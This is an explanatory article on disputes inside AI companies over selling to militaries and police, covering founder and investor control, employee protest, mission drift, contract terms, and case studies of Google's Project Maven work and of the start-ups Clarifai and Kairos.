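# Conflicts inside AI companies over the move from consumer products to government contracts

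## Who decides what an AI company sells

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell to individuals, businesses and governments. Much of the government work is routine, such as summarising forms or answering taxpayers' questions. Conflicts inside the companies have mostly been over sales to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. The best-known early dispute came in 2018, when Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage. Similar disputes have since broken out at start-ups with a few dozen employees and at the largest AI laboratories.

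Under company law, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive chooses which customers to pursue, with the board's approval for anything that changes the company's direction. But investors and engineers can also influence the decision without a vote, investors by declining to put in more money and engineers by resigning in the middle of a project.

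### Founders and investors

A founder usually starts with all the shares, all the board seats and the chief executive's job. But growth costs money, and young technology companies rarely own buildings or machinery that a bank would accept as security for a loan. They sell shares instead, often to venture capital funds, which buy stakes in many young companies in the hope that a few will multiply in value. A fund normally asks for a board seat along with its shares. The management scholar Noam Wasserman explains in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) that funds do this because no investment contract can cover every future decision, and a founder may want things from the company other than money, such as independence. From the fund's point of view, refusing to sell to an army would be another such goal.

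The board decides whether to change strategy, when to raise more money, whether to merge and who runs the company. Investors' contracts usually let them veto particular acts, such as selling the company or issuing new shares, but seldom the choice of a customer. Investors who want the company to seek or avoid government revenue therefore have to use their influence over the choice of chief executive and the next funding round. The funding round gives them influence because a start-up that spends more than it earns needs new money before its cash runs out.

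Some founders protect their control with shares that carry extra votes, such as the ten-vote shares held by Google's founders and by Mark Zuckerberg at Meta. A famous founder is also risky to dismiss, because recruits, customers and reporters may equate the company with its founder.

Few start-up founders are in such a strong position. Wasserman surveyed 6,130 American technology and life-science companies between 2005 and 2012. A founder was still chief executive in 49 per cent of them, and founders and other insiders held a majority of the board in only 21 per cent. Founders owned most of the shares in 41 per cent of the companies, but majority ownership had almost no statistical relation to whether they kept control of the board or remained chief executive.

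Founders tend to lose the chief executive's job early and against their will. In a 2012 talk, *When Founders are Replaced*, Wasserman said that half of founders had lost the post a little over four years after starting the company. By the third round of investment, 52 per cent had lost it, and boards had initiated 73 per cent of the replacements. Success can hasten the change, because selling a finished product may take skills that the founder lacks. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology in 1997, gave investors three of the five board seats over two funding rounds and lost the chief executive's post when the next round was due. His successor sold Wily for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could never have created that much value, but he still regretted his early decisions. At his next company he used his own money for as long as he could and kept control of the board.

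In Wasserman's terms, as Lewis (2011) explains in *Sometimes it's good to be a sellout*, a "king" wants to build an empire and change the world, while a "rich" founder wants financial gain and growth. Wasserman estimates that each level of control a founder keeps, meaning the chief executive's job or a majority of the board, goes with a valuation 17.1 to 22.0 per cent lower. (The coefficients, −0.158 and −0.199 on a logarithmic scale, actually imply drops of about 15 and 18 per cent; the published percentages measure the same gap upwards from the lower valuation.) The study does not establish whether control affects valuation or the reverse, since investors who believe in a company may both bid up its price and demand control. The median company in the survey had 26 employees and had raised $7 million, so the figures are a better guide to small AI start-ups than to laboratories that raise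 billions, two of which, OpenAI and Anthropic, also have unusual governance arrangements.

A founder can lose control without selling any shares. In a hypothetical company with 10 million shares and one vote per share, the founder has 6.2 million shares, early investors have 2.8 million and staff have 1 million. The company now needs $20 million. If it sells new shares at $10 each, the price the last buyers paid, it issues 2 million, and the founder's portion of the votes falls from 62 per cent to 51.7 per cent, still a majority.

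Suppose instead that growth has stalled and nobody will pay more than $4. This is a down round, a sale of new shares at a lower price than before. The company must now issue 5 million shares to raise the same money, and the founder's stake drops to 41.3 per cent. It often falls further, because early investors commonly hold a clause that gives them extra shares when the price falls. Under the usual formula their 2.8 million shares become 3.5 million, and the founder ends with 39.5 per cent. The other shareholders can then, if they agree, elect a board that will take the police or military contract the founder turned down. A down round was part of the dispute at Kairos, a facial-recognition start-up.

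### Staff

Employees of American companies seldom have a seat on the board. The researchers and engineers who build AI models have power because there are few of them and rival companies want to hire them. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, follows Haydn Belfield in crediting that scarcity and a shared culture for making past protests possible. These include the campaign against Project Maven and an anonymous letter in which Google and Amazon workers asked their employers to cancel a contract with Israel. Staff can also leak documents, refuse an assignment or resign. Some belong to a union, but US labour law requires employers to bargain over pay and working conditions and generally lets management choose the company's customers.

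The people who use these means are often safety-minded staff, who object to a use of AI or seek limits on it because misuse or unreliable systems could cause harm. Some of their colleagues regard defence work as a duty, and many others would rather just do their work. Start-ups also pay people partly in shares, which saves cash and ties them to the company's growth, so an engineer who campaigns against a large contract may be putting the value of their own savings at risk. Reis also sees signs that resistance to military work has weakened in recent years, based on reports and commentary rather than any count of protests.

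The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a country can leave (exit) or speak up to try to improve it (voice). Exit can undermine voice, as it did in Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways. The customers who cared most about quality took their business elsewhere, which did not improve the service and removed the people most likely to complain. The same can happen at an AI company. If the employees who care most about military uses resign, the next petition has fewer signatures and management faces less opposition. According to a summary of *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, loyalty slows exit and gives voice time to work.

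Hirschman allowed that some departures are also a form of protest. He placed the hippies of the 1960s closer to voice than earlier pioneers and immigrants because the hippies withdrew from conventional society so conspicuously, whereas the earlier groups had moved on and stopped caring about the place they left. A researcher who resigns with an open letter is doing something similar, and the letter may have more effect than the researcher's absence.

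Hirschman's scheme needs some adjustment for a workplace. *Employee Voice Before Hirschman* points out that his formal theory of voice concerned consumers. Freeman and Medoff applied it to employees in 1984. *Hirschman and Voice* adds that power needs closer attention between employer and employee than between a firm and its customers. Unlike a customer, an employee who complains risks losing a salary, and most employees at AI companies are easier to replace than the few researchers investors know by name.

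### Mission drift

Several AI companies began with a stated purpose beyond profit, such as making AI safe or spreading its benefits, and then found that they needed a great deal of revenue to pursue it. Social enterprises, which pursue a social aim by selling things, face the same problem, and *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) reviews research on them. They risk mission drift, a gradual movement away from the stated purpose, usually towards what brings in money. This happens partly because accountants have settled ways to track revenue, while people disagree about how to measure social good, so a shortfall in money shows up sooner.

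Staff often divide along the same line. In Bolivian microfinance, which makes small loans to poor entrepreneurs, Battilana and a colleague found former social workers in conflict with former bankers over whether to put profit or access to loans first. At French enterprises that train the long-term unemployed, staff argued over the more practical question of how many hours trainees should spend on the production line and how many with a social worker. Such disputes could nearly paralyse an organisation.

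Companies can avoid drifting from their mission. When borrowers at Avante, a Brazilian microfinance company, defaulted more often than expected, managers kept interest rates unchanged and accepted lower profits, which recovered once new mobile technology came in. A Cambodian data company counted the disadvantaged people it hired and promoted, and its board changed course when it saw from the figures that the company had missed its social goals. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) describes how hard this job is for boards, which must answer for both social and financial results, and to more than one group with a stake in the organisation.

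OpenAI and Anthropic both use a legal form called the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This gives directors room to turn down profitable contracts, but it does not require them to refuse any particular one.

Not every military sale is mission drift. A company that promised never to build weapons and then builds them has clearly drifted. If it promised to benefit humanity, executives and objectors can sincerely disagree about whether arming a democracy does that, and the founding documents rarely settle the question. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* names heavy reliance on one provider of resources as a cause of drift, which makes such reliance a clearer warning sign. A company's reliance on one buyer depends a good deal on the kind of customer it has.

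### What each kind of customer brings

| | Consumers | Businesses | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a sale | A few dollars a month each, from up to millions of people | Thousands to many millions of dollars a year | From a small trial to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Time to first payment | Minutes | Weeks or months | Months, sometimes years |
| Predictability | Users can cancel at any time | Contracts run for a year or more, then come up for renewal | Steady while the budget lasts, but exposed to elections and cancellation |
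| Dependence on one buyer | Almost none | Moderate, and heavy for a small supplier | High, because a few agencies do most of the buying |

Government contracts are slow to start, which puts off companies that would otherwise like the work. For the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Andrew Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms. Bowne found that the industry regarded the US Department of Defense as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Firms wanted quick awards, negotiable terms and room to change the product as they went along, but traditional procurement involves fixed requirements and regulations unknown in the commercial market. Bowne recommends wider use of "other transactions", which are agreements exempt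 from many of those rules.

Many AI firms were willing to work with the army, and paperwork was a large part of what stood in their way. This complicates the view that investors push reluctant technologists into military work. Private investment and civilian sales also funded most modern AI. A company with civilian customers can walk away from a government negotiation, which a traditional arms manufacturer that sells only to its own government can hardly do.

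### What the contracts contain

Press reports of government deals often quote the contract ceiling, the most an agency may spend. Actual spending can be far lower. A company might announce a $200 million ceiling while holding a firm order for $2 million and no promise of more. US agencies can also generally end a contract for their own convenience, so a start-up takes a serious risk if it hires on the assumption that it will be paid the full amount.

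AI companies publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with their models. A company's red lines are the limits it says it will not give up. The main ones in 2026 concern mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company can enforce these rules with ordinary customers because the model runs on servers where its staff can look for misuse and cut off an account.

Classified networks make this much harder. They are computer systems for secret information, closed to the public internet and to anyone without a security clearance. Once a model runs there, its maker may see little or nothing of its use, and the usage policy depends on the wording of the contract and on trust. The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, wants commercial models on these networks. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military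 Power*, by Annett and Giordano, describes plans to put models such as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the department's classified and unclassified networks.

The Department of War also wants suppliers to set fewer conditions. Its AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, quoted in Defense One (2026), gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. This all-lawful-uses term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's usage policy says. On Defense One's reading, a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the memo also called for the newest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to negotiate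 exceptions.

The government's best argument for the term is democratic. Elected officials and courts decide what a state may do, and a private company that can switch off a tool in the middle of an operation holds a power that nobody gave it. Suppliers reply that legislators wrote much of the law before these systems existed, so a use can be legal even though the public never debated it. The maker may also know better than the buyer where a model fails. Both sides' arguments are sound, and they conflict most where secrecy prevents outside checks.

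Civilian agencies have begun to write their own AI terms. At the start of October 2026, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, issued contract language for AI ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The text included changes that industry groups had requested, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gave 19 October as its effective date.

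### Three changes that people call a pivot

In the strict sense, a company pivots when its main customers or its main product change, though reporters and employees use the word for very different events. A start-up that drops a photo app and comes to rely on army contracts has pivoted. Companies usually pivot because the old product was not earning enough. That is also when investors have the most leverage and staff who joined for the old product have the most reason to leave.

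A company can become dependent on one government contract without anyone choosing it. If it earns $10 million a year, $6 million of it from a single agency, it may still have all its old customers and describe itself as it always has. But the agency can ask for new terms and expect to get them, since refusing would mean laying off much of the workforce. The agency may then have more say over what the company sells than the founder, the investors or the staff, and the change is better described as mission drift than as a deliberate choice.

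The largest technology companies mostly add government work to a much bigger business. For a company with annual revenue of $300 billion, a contract worth $200 million a year is less than a tenth of one per cent of revenue. Management can afford to give the contract up if enough employees object, and investors don't urgently need it. When executives keep such a contract anyway, they do so because they hope for larger orders later, want good relations with the current government, or believe the work is right.

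## Google and Project Maven, 2014 to 2019

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for about $600 million. DeepMind's founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. As part of the sale, they reportedly got Google to promise never to use their technology for military purposes. Founders who sell all their shares normally lose their say over which customers the company serves, and a clause in the sale contract was a way to keep some of it.

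The evidence for the promise is second-hand but fairly consistent. *The New York Times* reported in May 2018 that Google's agreement to acquire DeepMind ruled out military and surveillance uses. TIME repeated the claim in August 2024 without giving a source. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis, a DeepMind founder, that he had signed such a contract, and Hassabis did not dispute it. He denied having compromised and said that the world had become more dangerous and that DeepMind needed to work with governments. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders don't know its exact wording, any exceptions or the consequences if Google broke it.

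The ethics board that came with Google's purchase of DeepMind is better documented. Efrati (2014) reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* on the day the acquisition became public. According to The Guardian, senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed but refused to name its members. Hodson's 2019 magazine article, *DeepMind and Google*, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build. The article's account of the contract relies on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. TIME reported that the board met only once before Google replaced it with a company-wide policy.

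Any limits on military work that DeepMind's founders had secured applied only to DeepMind. Google's cloud division, which rents out computing power and software, was free to seek military customers and found one in 2017.

### What Maven did

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017, when the US military's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The first task, according to a Pentagon description quoted in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), was to build computer-vision software for people struggling with the "sheer volume" of footage from counterterrorism operations.

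Without object-recognition software, an analyst watches footage for hours and notes each vehicle, building or person of interest. The software is trained on images that people have labelled. It then marks and labels the objects it recognises in new footage, and the analyst checks the results. Google's first version was meant to detect and classify certain kinds of object and, to a limited extent, track them from frame to frame. The company said that the software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only".

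Analysts used drone footage to find targets as well as to watch roads and buildings, and a tool that finds vehicles faster can help with either. The software itself did not fly drones or fire missiles. But according to an internal timeline, Google's engineers were considering "more challenging use-cases" once the basic system worked, so even employees who believed Google's description could doubt that it would stay accurate.

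Google's role in Project Maven was secret. It was a subcontractor to ECS Federal, and neither company could issue a press release without the other's consent. (Clarifai, a New York start-up, also worked on Maven.) Emails from September 2017, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), show executives arguing over the secrecy from the start. Aileen Black, who sold to the government for Google Cloud, expected the news to get out and wanted Google to release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's chief scientist, had been promoting "Humanistic AI" to business customers and feared that headlines about Google secretly building AI weapons would damage that image. Google ultimately made no announcement.

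### The letter and the resignations

Staff began discussing Maven widely in late February 2018, after information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported the contract in early March, and many employees learned of it from the press.

A group of Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Diane Greene, who ran the cloud division, had already assured staff that the software would not operate drones or launch weapons. The letter's signatories replied that the military could easily use it for those purposes once Google had delivered it. They wrote that billions of people trusted Google with their personal lives, and that military work would damage the brand and make it harder to hire.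 They also argued that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement in such work did not excuse Google's.

The number of signatures was above 3,000 in April. HotHardware's *Controversial Google Project Maven Pentagon AI Drone Defense Contract* put it at about 4,000 around the start of June, and Sophos reported more than 4,500 a week later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employed about 85,000 people at the time, so roughly one in twenty had signed.

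About a dozen employees resigned, for reasons that included the ethics of the work, the secrecy and management's response to complaints. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees leave company over supplying Pentagon with AI* (2018) quotes one who told Gizmodo that leaving was "the strongest possible statement" available after raising concerns internally. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit used as a form of voice. The resignations and an open letter from more than 90 academics put the dispute back in the news in mid-May. The academics worried that the military might one day combine Google's data on people's everyday lives with its own surveillance and use both for targeted killing.

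### What the contract was worth

Greene told a staff meeting that the contract was for "only" $9 million. But Black wrote in a September 2017 email that the total deal was $25 million to $30 million, of which $15 million would go to Google over 18 months. Black added, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year."

The Intercept took the last figure as Google's expected revenue. It could also be the budget of the whole programme, which Google would have shared with other contractors, and the word "spend" fits that reading better. Either way, the sales team hoped for more than the first contract. Black linked Maven to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to commercial providers, apparently a reference to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Work on Maven was also speeding up the security certification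 that Google needed for such bids, which Black called "priceless".

Alphabet's revenue in 2017 was about $111 billion. The table compares each sum with it.

| Sum | What it covered | Yearly amount as a share of Alphabet's 2017 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $9 million | The contract, as Greene described it to staff | Under 0.01 per cent, even if paid in a single year |
| $15 million over 18 months | Google's part of the deal, in Black's email | About 0.01 per cent |
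| $250 million a year | Expected later spending on Maven | About 0.2 per cent |
| Up to $10 billion over ten years | JEDI, if Google had won all of it | About 0.9 per cent |

The Maven contract added new business to a very large company, and Google's main customers and products stayed the same. No investor needed the money. Executives who supported the contract mainly wanted what might follow from it. Google's cloud division was then well behind those of Amazon and Microsoft.

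### The case for the work

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Air Force officer who led Maven, saw the drone software as a beginning. In October 2017 he visited the team of about 50 people at Google and declared that the Pentagon should never again field anything "without a built-in AI capability". He made a more modest case for Maven itself, arguing that analysts were missing things because no one can watch video attentively for a whole shift. Software that did the tedious part would let them use their judgement where it mattered. If he was right, the software could also spare civilians, since a tired analyst is more likely to mistake a family car for a target.

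In public remarks in 2019, Shanahan partly blamed the dispute on Google's decision not to be open about the project, which let other people describe it first. He also thought it was better to have had the dispute in 2018 than on the edge of a war, when the Pentagon would be asking companies for urgent help.

Work, by then out of office, complained that the protesters considered the people the software might help kill but ignored the soldiers and allies it might save. He also found it odd that Google would turn down the Pentagon while opening an AI research centre in China, where the government could use the results. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, reportedly defended the project to staff by saying that peace was safer if armies worked with international companies like Google than if they relied entirely on nationalistic arms contractors.

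These arguments carry some weight, and the protesters did not really answer the point about tired analysts. They objected to the lack of any limit they could check. Google could say what its software did on delivery, but not which strikes the labelled footage would feed into or what the Pentagon would ask for next. Many of Google's employees and most of its users were also not American, so an appeal to help the US military was less persuasive to them.

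### The decision and the AI Principles

On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019 and would not seek another. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo. The Pentagon therefore had nine months to find a replacement.

Pichai had told employees that he wanted principles that "stood the test of time", as Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) reported. Google published its AI Principles on 7 June. They consist of seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and a list of applications that the company would not "design or deploy". Google's list had four exclusions:

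- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would still go ahead if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks".
- Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
- Tools that collect or use information for surveillance in breach of "internationally accepted norms", which Google did not define.
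- Any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

In the same document, Google promised to continue its work with governments and the military in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

Staff had asked for a ban on all warfare technology. The principles were much narrower, and it is unclear whether they would have excluded Maven. The principal purpose of labelling drone footage is to help someone look at it. Whether this "directly" facilitates injury depends on how the analyst's work connects to a strike, which Google was in a poor position to know. The surveillance clause might have applied, but only if the drone flights broke some accepted norm. Google's management would decide such questions, and nobody outside the company could enforce the answer. The company removed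 the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

The principles had some effect in the meantime. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, saying it could not be sure the work would fit them. It also lacked security certifications for parts of the contract, so it may have given up less than it appeared to. DeepMind, as Nover notes, signed a public pledge that year not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

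### Who took over Maven

Google remained partly involved in Project Maven after March 2019. That month The Intercept (2019) published an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over the work. The new contractor would run some of its workloads on Google's ordinary cloud service, which Walker described as "basic compute" without Google's AI tools. An internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

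The arrangement was consistent with Google's principles, under which the company would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something to order. An engineer who had objected to writing targeting software may have accepted renting out servers, but one who wanted Google out of the business of war would have objected to both.

Several contractors worked on Maven afterwards, the most important being Palantir, a data-analysis company that had served intelligence agencies since its early years and whose executives regarded military work as a duty. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors for commanders and helps them choose targets. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave it a contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. The protest had left the Pentagon with a supplier whose staff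 were much less likely to object.

### Why Google gave way

The contract was easy to give up because it was small and Google only had to let it expire. Cancelling it would have risked a legal dispute and a reputation for unreliability.

Google's executives knew that the company also depended on the public's goodwill. Li's emails and the staff letter, written months apart by people on different sides of the contract, express almost the same fear about the brand. One of the employees who resigned told Gizmodo that a small start-up might have to take whatever clients it could find, but Google did not.

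Google's researchers and engineers also had power, because they could easily have found work elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps a customer's data physically separate and that Google needed for more sensitive government contracts. Their refusal was the clearest sign of this power because it could delay the sales plan, not just embarrass the company as thousands of signatures had.

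Finally, Google's leaders disagreed about the contract. Greene's division wanted it, but researchers at DeepMind opposed it, and *The New York Times* reported that the laboratory's leaders were against military work altogether. Pichai had to choose between senior colleagues, so siding with the protesters did not mean overruling all of management.

Employees at Microsoft and Amazon protested in the same period but did not end the contracts, so comparing those companies with Google helps to show which of these conditions mattered most.

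At Microsoft, more than a hundred employees signed a letter in June 2018 asking the company to cancel a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which was then involved in separating migrant families at the border. In October, an anonymous group urged Microsoft not to bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud computing contract. In February 2019, others asked it to drop a contract worth up to $479 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers, saying they had not signed up to develop weapons. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, responded that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. Brad Smith, its president, had already said that employees who objected to a project could ask to move to another. The offer was humane, but it also moved the most determined opponents off the project. Microsoft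 kept both contracts and won JEDI in October 2019. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 after a long legal challenge from Amazon.

In a June 2018 letter, Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, to stop selling Rekognition, a facial-recognition service, to police forces. They also wanted Amazon to stop hosting Palantir, whose software ICE used. By October, according to an anonymous employee, 450 people had signed the letter. Bezos said that month that the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Department of Defense. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police until June 2020, when it paused those sales during the nationwide protests over the murder of George Floyd.

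Thousands of employees protested at Google, compared with hundreds at Microsoft and Amazon. The companies' leaders also differed. Microsoft's Nadella and Smith and Amazon's Bezos defended military work publicly and without hesitation. Their companies had sold to government for years, and few of their employees can have joined believing they never would. The small size of the Maven contract clearly does not suffice to explain why Google chose not to renew it, because Microsoft, with about the same revenue as Alphabet, kept an ICE contract hardly larger than Google's share of Maven. Google's consumer brand does not suffice either, since few companies are better known to shoppers than Amazon. All three companies employed AI researchers whom rivals wanted to hire.

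Three companies are too few to separate these causes. Google's leaders may have been divided partly because so many staff were angry, and so many staff may have signed because they could see that the leaders were divided.

Probably only a minority of people in the industry shared the protesters' views in 2018. In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published a survey of 160 AI professionals working in the United States. Slightly under 40 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Department of Defense, about as many were neutral, and roughly a quarter felt negative. Respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and people with strong opinions may have been more inclined to reply. At Google, though,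 the objectors were numerous enough, and some of them hard enough to replace, that management preferred to lose the contract.

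## Clarifai and Kairos: two start-ups divided over government customers, 2017 to 2019

Clarifai, a New York start-up with about a hundred employees, worked on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. Its founder wanted the government work, but some of his staff did not. The contract was larger than any commercial contract Clarifai had signed, whereas Google could give up its own part in Maven with almost no effect on its revenue. At Kairos, a facial-recognition company in Miami, the founder publicly refused to sell to the police in 2018. A few months later, the company nearly ran out of money and its board dismissed him. He blamed his dismissal partly on a chairman who, he said, wanted police customers. The chairman denied it.

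### Clarifai before Maven

Matt Zeiler founded Clarifai in 2013 to sell software that recognises what is in a picture. Websites used it to find nudity, online shops to sort their stock, and doctors to spot signs of disease. In the company's early years, staff discussed whether to work with the military and with pornography companies, which had asked for software to classify videos by the acts in each scene. *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* (Bloomberg, 2018) reported that Clarifai had decided to avoid both, citing three people with knowledge of the conversation.

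Zeiler agrees that such discussions took place but says he never ruled out working with the military. Bloomberg cites no written policy, and both sides could be recalling events honestly. Zeiler may have made what he saw as a temporary decision, which employees understood as a lasting commitment.

By 2017 Clarifai would have benefited from a large customer. Most of its contracts were small, and a few clients supplied most of its revenue. Sales were slow that year, according to someone who knew the finances, and the vice-presidents of product, engineering and research all left, the last two after only a few months. Clarifai had raised $40 million from investors. Zeiler said it had no cash-flow problems and had recently made a profit in some months.

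The Department of Defense hired Clarifai for Maven that summer. Amy Liu, who worked on the project, said the contract was worth $7 million over six months. Clarifai declined to comment on the figure. If Liu was right, that was more than a sixth of all the money investors had put into the company. One former employee called the contract a lifeline, but Zeiler rejected that description.

### Secrecy towards the staff

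About ten people worked on Maven, at first in a windowless room with covered glass doors. Zeiler offered them financial incentives and warned that they might have to work through holidays. In *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, a 2019 NPR report that KQED republished, Zeiler says the contract required secrecy, but that he briefed everyone on the project before they wrote any code.

Three former employees gave a different account, telling Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the work even to the people doing it, which had not happened with any other contract. An anonymous member of the team told NPR that many people in the room were not entirely clear about what the technology was for. The team later received an email with some details and a brief reference to Project Maven.

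These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Clarifai says it told the whole company about a "government initiative" once the first contract was final. A briefing on detecting objects in aerial images could have satisfied Zeiler and still left an engineer unsure whether the results would help someone choose a target.

Some workers resented that the company had acted without reopening the earlier discussion. Four former employees said that Zeiler's lack of candour had damaged morale and trust and made recruitment harder. Two members of the project team, about a fifth of it, asked to leave, one of them because of a personal objection to working for the government. Zeiler moved both to other work. Many people in the wider company were comfortable with the project. Nobody knows how many objected, and even the project's opponents found it hard to say.

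At least two employees left Clarifai because they feared that military work would crowd out everything else. One of them did not object to Palantir doing such work, but said Clarifai's culture was "kind of the opposite".

Secrecy also made it harder for Clarifai's staff to protest. Everyone at the company had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and its part in Maven did not become public until June 2018, about a year after the work began. Google's employees, by contrast, could campaign openly once they learned of Maven.

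### Amy Liu's complaint

It became public because of a security complaint. Liu, also an Air Force captain, told the Department of Defense that Clarifai had suffered a breach, and then spoke to Wired. According to SC Magazine, Liu alleged in a lawsuit that the company had dismissed her for asking it to report the incident. Wired also obtained an internal report about malware from Russia, dating from November 2017, that might have exposed the company's code and its customers' data.

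Zeiler gave Clarifai's version in the company's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018). He wrote that an untargeted bot had reached an isolated research server, and that an outside security firm found it had not accessed any data, algorithms or code. He also said that government customers did not use Clarifai's own servers, and that the company had voluntarily told its customers, including the relevant team at the Department of Defense, after completing a full assessment.

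Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) reports an allegation that Clarifai did not immediately inform the Defense Department of the breach. Clarifai said it investigated first, so the two sides may both be right about the timing. Liu later reached a settlement that forbade interviews, which left open how serious the breach was and the reason for the dismissal.

Liu, an Air Force officer, thought the company was careless with a military project, but did not object to military work as such in the reported complaint. The complaint still helped colleagues who wanted no such project, because it brought Maven into the open.

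### Zeiler's defence and the Washington subsidiary

Zeiler refused to confirm to Wired that Clarifai worked on Maven, but defended the project in a blog post the next day. He argued that Maven served Clarifai's stated mission to "accelerate the progress of humanity" by saving the lives of soldiers and civilians. He said that the Pentagon was getting the same software any developer could buy, and that what Clarifai learned from the project would also be useful in disaster response and search and rescue. He considered America's security one of society's best interests, and therefore a proper use of the company's resources.

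When he later discussed targeting with NPR, he said that soldiers would carry out their missions anyway and that better software would help them do so accurately. In the worst case the target might be a person, he said, but it would often be an empty weapons store or a bridge. He argued that greater accuracy would also mean fewer civilian deaths.

Zeiler also had business reasons. He told Bloomberg that he had always seen Maven as a tryout with the Department of Defense and that government contracting could grow faster than the commercial side. A Bloomberg analyst counted more than two dozen open federal tenders that called for computer vision or image processing, most of them from the department.

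Later in 2018 Clarifai opened a Washington subsidiary, Neural Net One, solely for government work. It was to seek contracts in defence and intelligence, as well as in disaster relief, border security and environmental monitoring. Sean Alger, who had experience selling software to governments, ran it with a staff of 11, just over a tenth of Clarifai's workforce. Zeiler said staffing issues were one reason for letting it operate autonomously. Like Microsoft's offer to transfer objectors, this kept unwilling employees away from the work without giving them a say in whether the company did it.

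According to Zeiler and Alger, employees' doubts about Maven eased once they knew more about the project. Alger mentioned a favourable staff poll but gave no numbers. He also saw an advantage in the protests elsewhere, since Google was one of his largest competitors and its withdrawal would improve his chances.

It is hard to say whether Clarifai had pivoted. It kept its commercial customers while adding a new business, and neither man would predict how much revenue would eventually come from the government. But Clarifai's largest contract exceeded all its others, so the company had already begun to depend on one buyer.

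Investors' role in the decision is also unclear. Matt Murphy, an investor who sat on Clarifai's board, told Bloomberg that the new focus was a good thing "from a patriotic standpoint", but this does not show that he pushed for it. The former employees complained about Zeiler, who described government work as his own plan for growth.

### Liz O'Sullivan's letter

Liz O'Sullivan joined Clarifai in early 2017 and became its director of customer solutions. She had admired the company for giving its software to charities, students and researchers. After months of worrying about Maven, she decided that she could not change the company's direction, and on 16 January 2019 she sent Zeiler a letter, copied to the whole staff. Writing on behalf of a group of employees (Associated Press, 2019), she asked who Clarifai's customers were, whether the company would vet how they used its software, and whether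 that software would end up in weapons.

O'Sullivan also asked Zeiler to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. He answered at a staff meeting a week later. O'Sullivan writes in *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work* (2019), an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, that Zeiler was "totally willing" to sell autonomous weapons technology to the US government.

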